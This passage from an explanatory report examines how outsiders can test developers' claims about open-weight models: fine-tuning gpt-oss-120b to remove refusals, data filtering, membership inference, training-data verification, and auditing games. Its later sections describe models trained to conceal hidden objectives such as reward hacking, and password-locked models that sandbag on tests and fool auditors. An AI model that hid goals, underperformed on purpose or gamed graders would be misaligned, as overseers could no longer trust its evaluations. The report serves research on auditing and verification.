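Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that describing their procedure could help attackers. They judged an outline safe enough to publish but kept the fine-tuned weights private. They had good reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who downloaded them would get a model that no longer refused and already had the extra training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such secrecy may keep hazardous information from spreading but also makes it harder for others to verify the quality of a test.

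The same argument is much weaker for the thresholds, because nobody could learn how to make a pathogen from a cut-off score on a biology test.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to comment on its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, improve the fine-tuning or the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether to release the weights.

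METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and test transcripts. The transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR does not list the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b among the materials it received, so it reviewed the experiment's design more than its outcome.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent, including one to run more checks on ProtocolQA. Each question in ProtocolQA describes a laboratory procedure containing an error, along with the bad result, and asks how to fix the procedure. The test mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might have counted as High.

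METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. The correction made the models look less capable and further from the High threshold. It may well have been right, but outsiders have only the corrected scores, so they cannot tell how large the error was or whether any model had passed an expert baseline before the fix.

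OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It is a useful second check, but it has only 52 questions, so a score close to the 36.4% expert mark has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The test therefore could not reliably distinguish a model slightly below the mark from one slightly above it.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that draws on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds recorded in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

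OpenAI reports that every model it tested on the multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge beat the 63% expert score and none beat the 80% one. So gpt-oss-120b passed if the threshold was 63%, but not if it was 80%. Without knowing the threshold, a reader with every score still could not work out how close gpt-oss-120b came to High, or be sure that OpenAI had kept the threshold fixed after seeing the results.

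OpenAI and METR also describe OpenAI's response to the review differently. OpenAI lists "We clarified the preparedness criteria" among the changes it made, but METR counts the recommendation to clarify them as only partially addressed. According to OpenAI's card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations in all and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR takes the card to mean that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the rows of METR's summary table add up to eight. Counting the partially addressed recommendation would bring the total to nine, but neither document explains the difference.

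The nondisclosure agreement affected what METR could publish. METR had described how the published paper's treatment of the thresholds differed from that in an earlier draft, but removed the passage at OpenAI's request because drafts were confidential. METR disclosed the edit, so readers know that the two versions treated the thresholds differently, but not how. METR says its conclusions did not change.

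### Why outsiders could refute the claim but not confirm it

A single version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned to High capability would refute OpenAI's claim, but as with any absence claim, failed attempts to produce one cannot confirm it. OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do.

Even refuting the claim would be difficult in practice. A researcher who trained gpt-oss-120b to outperform o3 would show that OpenAI had underestimated what fine-tuning could do, but without the thresholds they could not show that the model had reached High. Stronger evidence might require a trial comparing novices' progress with and without the model. A responsible researcher might decide not to publish a success, and a criminal would have no reason to announce one. The lack of a public refutation therefore only weakly supports the claim.

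The claim also depends on how much the attacker can spend. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with several million dollars could therefore afford about as much computing as OpenAI used to train the model. OpenAI left estimates of the cost of harmful fine-tuning for later work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of such a budget its own fine-tuning experiment used.

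The claim's assumptions did not cover richer groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a hacking exercise on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 5% and 12 attempts, this is about 46%. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* with *k*ᵅ, where a value of α below 1 makes each extra attempt count for less. With α at 0.5, the chance falls to about 16%.

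Based on a curve fitted to the test results, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set. OpenAI's reported scores are based on up to 12 attempts per exercise. Hundreds of attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but they could easily reveal an intruder on a live network.

Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may not have reached the model's full potential. Their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Their result could also become outdated, because people keep their copies of the weights while training methods improve. In 2025, OpenAI judged all the models it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. By September 2026, it had a model at "Critical",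 the level above High, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Some of the methods behind that progress might also work on gpt-oss-120b.

Since the release, outsiders have done more to remove refusals than to repeat the rest of the experiment. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face. These confirm that refusals are easy to remove, but provide little evidence of how capable training in biology or hacking could make a model. Public attempts to repeat that training on gpt-oss-120b with a comparable budget are hard to find.

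*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides a way to measure the effect of removing a model's safeguards. The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with model size. Anyone could apply the toolkit to gpt-oss.

### The same argument in 2026

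Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning has since become a standard recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

The American company Thinking Machines made a similar case for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons and hacking tasks, and concluded that they added no material risk beyond existing open models. It also gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity.

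Thinking Machines says it removed Inkling's refusals but doesn't mention training the model further in dangerous subjects, so its test appears less demanding than OpenAI's. The difference may be small in biology, where much of the improvement in OpenAI's test came from removing refusals. Outsiders also have fewer results to examine, because Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for how often the model refuses harmful requests but none for dangerous capabilities with the refusals removed. Anyone with enough hardware can download Inkling and run such tests, but there are no published scores to compare with the results.

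Governments tested another large model, Kimi K3, before its weights became public. Moonshot launched it on its own service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model initial access to a simulated corporate network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive work, so the evaluators did not need to remove refusals first.

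That one success proves a presence claim. It is not directly comparable with the failures of 2025, because OpenAI's simulated networks were different, but it shows how quickly the open models available for comparison can change. Each such release makes it easier for a developer to argue that a new model adds little to existing risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High in this way without any single model making a clear jump, so they recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

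### What a reviewer with the fine-tuned model could add

SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b before the release. Its tests included long biological design tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found this version generally better than R1-0528 but less reliable and less thorough than o3. This gives OpenAI's biology results some outside support, though the public account of SecureBio's findings comes from OpenAI.

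A reviewer with the fine-tuned weights could continue the training. If scores kept rising, that would show OpenAI had stopped too early. Its claim would be more convincing if they levelled off under several training methods. The reviewer could also test the model on new questions, to check that the training had not just taught it to do well on familiar tests. For cybersecurity, they could give the model better tools and more attempts.

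OpenAI has since given SecureBio access to a closed model with its safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the launch candidate and a "railfree" version, and its benchmark scores and a full description of the methods are on SecureBio's own website. A similar arrangement for an open-weight model would let outsiders read a reviewer's findings without giving anyone else the dangerous weights. If OpenAI also showed the reviewer its thresholds and proof of when it set them, the reviewer could say whether that version fell short of High, and by how much.

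## Filtered training data: the claim that dangerous material was left out

Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, so some developers also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. They filter the training data, deleting documents on chosen topics before training. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is a process claim, and outsiders often have only a sentence or two to judge it by.

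### What a system card discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the training data of a closed reasoning model in one paragraph. OpenAI writes that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks." OpenAI says it also uses safety classifiers, programs that label text, to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. The only harmful material OpenAI names is explicit content, such as sexual content involving a minor.

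The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card does not specify whether the filter covered weapons. Its phrase "prevent or reduce" would be accurate whether OpenAI removed every harmful document or only a few. The card gives no amounts or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmful text got through. It also does not specify which stages of training the filter covered. OpenAI lists data from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. If OpenAI filtered only the web pages, a later stage could have put the same knowledge back through other sources, such as licensed scientific papers. OpenAI does not claim that filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of the model, which it treats as High capability in biology and chemistry and covers with other safeguards.

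Other developers have been similarly brief. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several that mention filtering for harmful content, but says none explains precisely what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result. These details matter because filtering does not always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts experiments in which filtering worked with gpt-oss, citing OpenAI's own tests as evidence that filtering was ineffective there. It says precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit the amount of data filtered or the computing used to filter it.

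### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of whether filtering works. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They used the topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, had extracted from scientific papers on those topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then score the rest and reject those above a threshold. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. These included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because dangerous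 knowledge on the web does not always look like a scientific paper. Even when they applied both stages to all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using 500 billion tokens of web text in the main phase and 50 billion tokens richer in instructions and specialist material in the final phase. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed.

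Scores on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark would have been misleading, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options together, and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each one.

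| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Options scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the scores in the harder format down to about chance, with little effect on general ability. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that takes much less compute, did the same when applied to the unfiltered model. It scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes harmful text. On ordinary questions, the circuit-broken models did about as badly as the filtered ones.

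The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. The difference was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had prevented the model from acquiring it.

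Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 new questions that each came with a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker who can find the right document can read it without a model, so this weakness matters most when the model also helps interpret or apply the document.

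The resistance to fine-tuning also looks weaker when measured in dollars than in training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would take about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, or $50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

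Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on viruses but largely preserved it on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, but even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring the lost performance cost about $80. Viral sequences are presumably much easier to collect than expert writing on weapons, so the result may indicate what happens when data is easy to get.

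Neither experiment provides much evidence about a model the size of GPT-5.4. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not turn their models into assistants. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew, but notes that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but works much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

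### What the released models let others check

The difference between the *Deep Ignorance* release and a typical system card is large.

| Artifact | GPT-5.4 Thinking | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | "Rigorous filtering" and "safety classifiers" | Code and a description of each stage |
| Amount removed | Nothing | Percentages for each phase of training |
| Weights | None | 18 models, most with intermediate checkpoints |
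| Unfiltered model for comparison | None | Included |
| Training data | A list of broad sources | The data mixes, but not the set of removed documents |

The unfiltered model is the most useful item. It has the same design as the filtered models and had the same amount of training, so an outsider who finds a difference in biology knowledge can attribute it to the data with some confidence. Anyone can rerun the tests, write new questions, or try a fine-tuning method the original researchers did not think of. If such a method recovered the missing knowledge in 100 steps, it would refute the claim that the filtered models resist relearning it. Outside researchers can also compare the models' internal workings to see how missing knowledge differs from hidden knowledge.

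The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution. But the collection they started from is public, so someone with the filtering code could probably reconstruct much of the removed material.

### What weights alone reveal

Most open-weight models are released without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Suppose anyone can download Heron, the hypothetical model whose developer claims to have filtered weapons chemistry out of the pretraining data. An outsider tests Heron on weapons chemistry, and it scores no better than chance. The filter may have worked. The developer may instead have trained on unfiltered data and suppressed the knowledge afterwards, as circuit breaking does. Or Heron may be able to answer correctly but not do so, either because post-training taught it to do badly on such questions or because it detects that it is being tested.

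With the weights, the outsider can fine-tune Heron on ordinary text and test it again. If its scores on the dangerous material suddenly recovered, that would be strong evidence that the knowledge had been there all along, and so that the filter had missed a good deal or never existed. If Heron still did poorly, it would be much less likely that the developer had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining, at least with the methods O'Brien and colleagues tested.

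But lasting ignorance does not prove that the developer left the documents out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interleaved ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge then took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone. A developer who did the same with weapons chemistry would have used the dangerous documents throughout training. Heron's ignorance would last, but the claim that pretraining excluded those documents would be false.

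High scores are also ambiguous. A model might piece together dangerous abilities from harmless documents that a filter rightly approves, though Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Test scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about dangerous biology to a filtered model's training data, its score often rose. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the model exploit patterns in the questions.

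### Membership inference

An outsider might try a more direct approach and ask whether a model trained on one particular document. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each token)

A model tends to have a slightly lower loss on text it was trained on. The tester chooses a threshold and classifies any text with a loss below it as part of the training set. To compute the loss, the tester needs the weights or a service that reveals token probabilities.

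Researchers usually score these methods by the chance that they rank a random training text above a random unseen one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some early scores were well above that, but they came from faulty tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. Without using the model at all, a simple program that counted words could tell old articles from new ones well enough to pick out 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others.

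Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the training data, its order and the intermediate checkpoints. They picked a checkpoint partway through training and treated text before it as seen and text after it as unseen. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets differed only by chance. On the Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513. On a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the best of five scored 0.521, within the margin of error of 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

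A method that takes much more compute does better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to study it. For each text, they compared the tested model's loss with the losses of 128 reference models, only some of which had trained on that text. Under normal training conditions, the method scored up to 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights, but only 0.553 for one with about a billion. It worked better when the model had seen each text more than once. To use it, a tester has to know how the developer trained the model and have a pool of text that includes the training data, and an outsider with all of that would have little need for membership inference.

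Even a method that ranked texts well would have trouble proving that a developer used a document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain that the accuser must show a low false-positive rate. Suppose Heron's loss on a paper about nerve agents is suspiciously low. That is convincing only if such a low loss would be rare among versions of Heron trained without the paper:

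False-positive rate = Pr(the test flags the paper | the model trained without it)

The probability is defined over training runs, so measuring it would mean training Heron many times without the paper. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the money to do that.

Testers therefore substitute other texts that Heron cannot have been trained on, such as papers published after its training ended. These differ in date and subject, like the Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the substitute fails even without such differences. Suppose that models are trained without the nerve agent paper, and that their loss on it is 0 in half of the training runs and 1 in the other half, while their loss on every other unseen paper is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would have a false-positive rate of 50% for the nerve agent paper, but testers who measured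 the rate on the other papers would get zero.

An author could use an unpublished draft of the same paper for comparison. But once the final version is public, other people may quote and discuss it, and a model can learn its content from what they write without training on the paper itself.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a canary, a random string that the owner inserts into a document before publishing it. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to a paper, then ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss, lowest first. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to have any rank. Treating a place in the top *k* as evidence of training therefore gives a false positive with a chance of at most *k* in a billion, or one in a million for the top 1,000. The other two kinds of evidence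 are a statistical watermark in the text and a long passage that the model reproduces word for word.

Any of these could refute, but not confirm, a claim that a filter had removed everything on a topic. Models forget much of what they train on, so a model that can't reproduce a canary number may still have trained on it once.

### Searching open data

When a developer publishes the training data, outsiders can inspect it directly instead of inferring what it contains. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, were an early example, trained on public data in a known order. *OLMo* (2024), the paper accompanying the Allen Institute for AI's first open models, lists the full pretraining data, more than 500 checkpoints and tools for seeing which data the model had trained on at each step as part of the release. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also released the post-training data, so outsiders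 can check whether later training stages reintroduced material that a filter had removed.

The Allen Institute also built a search tool for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning them for each answer would be too slow, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, which lets it look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

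In one example, the model solved a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a step of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't prove the document caused the output, since the model might have produced the same words without it. The tool also finds only verbatim matches, so it would miss a translated or reworded recipe for a toxin. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code was enough to stop OLMoTrace from tracing longer passages to their source.

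Outsiders would do better to check a filtering claim by searching the data directly. "This dataset contains no instructions for making nerve agents" is a claim of absence, but the dataset is finite, so a program can examine every document. The result depends on how well the program defines dangerous text. Reading a sample would not be enough. If reviewers read 3,000 random documents and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of dangerous documents at 0.1%. In a collection of 3.2 billion documents, that still allows for as many as 3.2 million dangerous ones. It would be more practical to run several independent classifiers over the whole collection and have experts read what they flag.

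Open data has other uses in safety research, such as searching for hidden objectives in a model. But an outsider who finds nothing dangerous in a published dataset must still trust that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

### Checking that the data produced the weights

An outsider could test this claim by repeating the training. For Olmo 3's larger model, that would take about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including post-training. The new model would still not match the original exactly, because small hardware variations add up over a long run.

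Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper method that they call proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the later one. If *W*₀ is the earlier checkpoint, *W*₁ the later one and *V* the verifier's own result, the error is

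*e* = distance(*V*, *W*₁) / average of distance(*V*, *W*₀) and distance(*W*₁, *W*₀)

Dividing each error by the distance the weights moved makes errors comparable between segments. An honest developer's segments should have only small errors, caused by hardware. If the developer secretly used different data, the errors should be larger.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can retrain only a few segments and needs a less demanding test to choose them. Choi and colleagues found that a model's loss on a text, relative to its loss on unseen text, tends to be lowest just after the model trains on that text, and then gradually rises again. A verifier can look for this pattern at every checkpoint. It will be missing if the developer invented some checkpoints or skipped much of the declared data. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute used for the original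 training.

After training, a dishonest developer might also construct a false dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would then produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

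The researchers tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and caught several kinds of cheating, such as joining two training runs together. They also found the expected memory pattern in Pythia. This is good evidence that Pythia trained on the published data in the published order, but it is not a full proof, because EleutherAI had not derived the data order from a fingerprint. Few developers have released enough for outsiders to run even this check.

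The method is weakest at detecting small additions, which are what a filtering claim most needs it to catch. Choi and colleagues could detect undeclared data by retraining the segment that contained it, but they acknowledge that a modest amount hidden in a few segments would escape. If a developer divided training into 100 segments and hid data in half of them, a verifier who retrained five at random would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one that contained hidden data. If the developer hid it all in one segment, the chance would be 5%. A large addition might be detectable because it moved the weights unusually far, but dangerous text takes up little space. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning come to about 150 million tokens, or 0.03% of what their models trained on. In a single segment of an 18-segment run, they would make up about 0.5% of the data, compared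 with 5% for the smaller of the two additions in Choi and colleagues' main test.

The proposal also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training and nobody can specify it in advance. Reinforcement learning is an important stage in the training of R1, gpt-oss and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The verifier needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a secure computing cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the evidence, might one day make this disclosure unnecessary.

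### Why developers keep training data private

Copyright is one reason developers withhold their training data. Zhang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI, Stability AI and GitHub over the use of protected work in training. Membership inference cannot prove that a work was used, but a published dataset could, so a developer facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive not to publish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool could expose copyrighted, personal or toxic text, even though the data it searches are already public.

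Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some training data than other data. OpenAI's sources include material from users, which it could hardly publish in full, and data from partners, whose contracts may forbid publication. These concerns are weaker for public web pages, although a searchable collection makes scattered personal details easier to find. Competition is a reason to withhold almost all the data, since the choice and mixture of data are a large part of what distinguishes one developer's model from another's.

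The argument that publishing would be hazardous is strong for the documents that a filter removed, because together they would give an attacker a convenient library and ready-made material for fine-tuning. It is much weaker for the data that remained, because they would be dangerous to publish only if the filter had not worked very well.

A developer with good reasons to withhold every document could still describe the filter in general terms, say which stages of training it covered, and report how much it removed and how often it erred on a labelled test set. It could also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and publish their scores. These disclosures would give outsiders a specific claim to test, although proving that the developer had applied the filter to its main model would take a verifier with access to the data and checkpoints. O'Brien and colleagues published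 their filter's design, the percentages it removed and the scores of both kinds of model, and withheld only the removed documents.

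## Hidden objectives and backdoors: the claim that nothing is concealed in the weights

A developer may make claims about what a model will do, as well as about what filtering kept it from learning. Suppose Heron's system card contains the sentence "Heron has no hidden objectives and no backdoors." A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, even when asked. A backdoor is a concealed rule that changes a model's behavior when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

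This absence claim is harder to test than the one about chemical weapons because an outsider doesn't know what to look for. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence on such matters, and that behavioral tests cannot verify them. Researchers have studied the problem through auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and another tries to find it.

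### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what it was hiding. The model's objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a grader in ways its designers did not intend. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the teams found the objective. The game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, inspired several later ones.

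The game also inspired one of the methods that Sheshadri and colleagues use to implant behaviors, which is to train a model on documents that describe a behavior instead of on examples of it. In their version, the documents were 40,000 invented evaluation reports describing the habits of a fictional AI model. The real model trained on them adopted those habits when a prompt identified it as the fictional one.

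Seth and Sankarapu, apparently describing the Anthropic game, write that teams with interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal computations) did materially better than the team without access to the data. As they describe it, the teams differed in both tools and data, so the comparison cannot show how much either one helped. Separating the two effects matters for open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can use interpretability tools but usually cannot search the training data.

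Three out of four is an encouraging result, but the only model in the game did contain something hidden, so the game couldn't measure how often auditors raise a false alarm about a harmless model. An outsider examining Heron would need to know that rate too.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included harmless models as decoys. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities during a test. Sandbagging would undermine results such as METR's for R1 and OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which rely on low scores reflecting limited ability.

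A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a "password", which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. One of these, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated the answers of a version with 8 billion. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was two-space indentation in the descriptions of its tools, instead of the usual four. The red team gave two of the three harmless models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

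The blue team had the weights of all five models and had to identify which were sandbagging. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three harmless models and recommended Cedar, the other sandbagging model, as the only one fit to deploy.

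In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it now wrongly cleared Oak, so its total rose only to two out of five. Guessing would have produced two or three correct answers on average. Five models and one blue team are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results show that skilled auditors with access to the weights can do badly.

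Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try training on the hacking exercises, where later analysis suggests it would have detected Oak's sandbagging.

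An outsider with open weights can fine-tune a model on a few correct answers before testing what it can do, so they don't need to decide whether it was sandbagging. But correct answers may be hard to get for the most dangerous tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

### Success rates by tool

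Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behavior through either invented documents or example conversations, then trained the model not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

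The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any matched the implanted behavior. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions and answers | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Questions and answers | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a second AI model | Control of the exact input | 58.0% |
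| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Control of the exact input | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the agent has begun, with the same help | Control of the exact input | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activations toward honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without examining the model's internals, but they require control over the exact text it processes, including the formatting that normally separates the user's messages from the model's. A hosted chat service may not provide that control. Anyone who runs downloaded weights has it, so the weights can help even an auditor who has no interpretability tools.

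Different tools also worked for different behaviors. The agent rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. But when the agent had a model with this favoritism write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. On one version, the agent discovered the model's skepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 14 of 16 using a tool that translates internal activations into plain language.

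The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model it was testing. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden objective would resemble. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so stronger agents would probably succeed more often.

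### Backdoors in the training data

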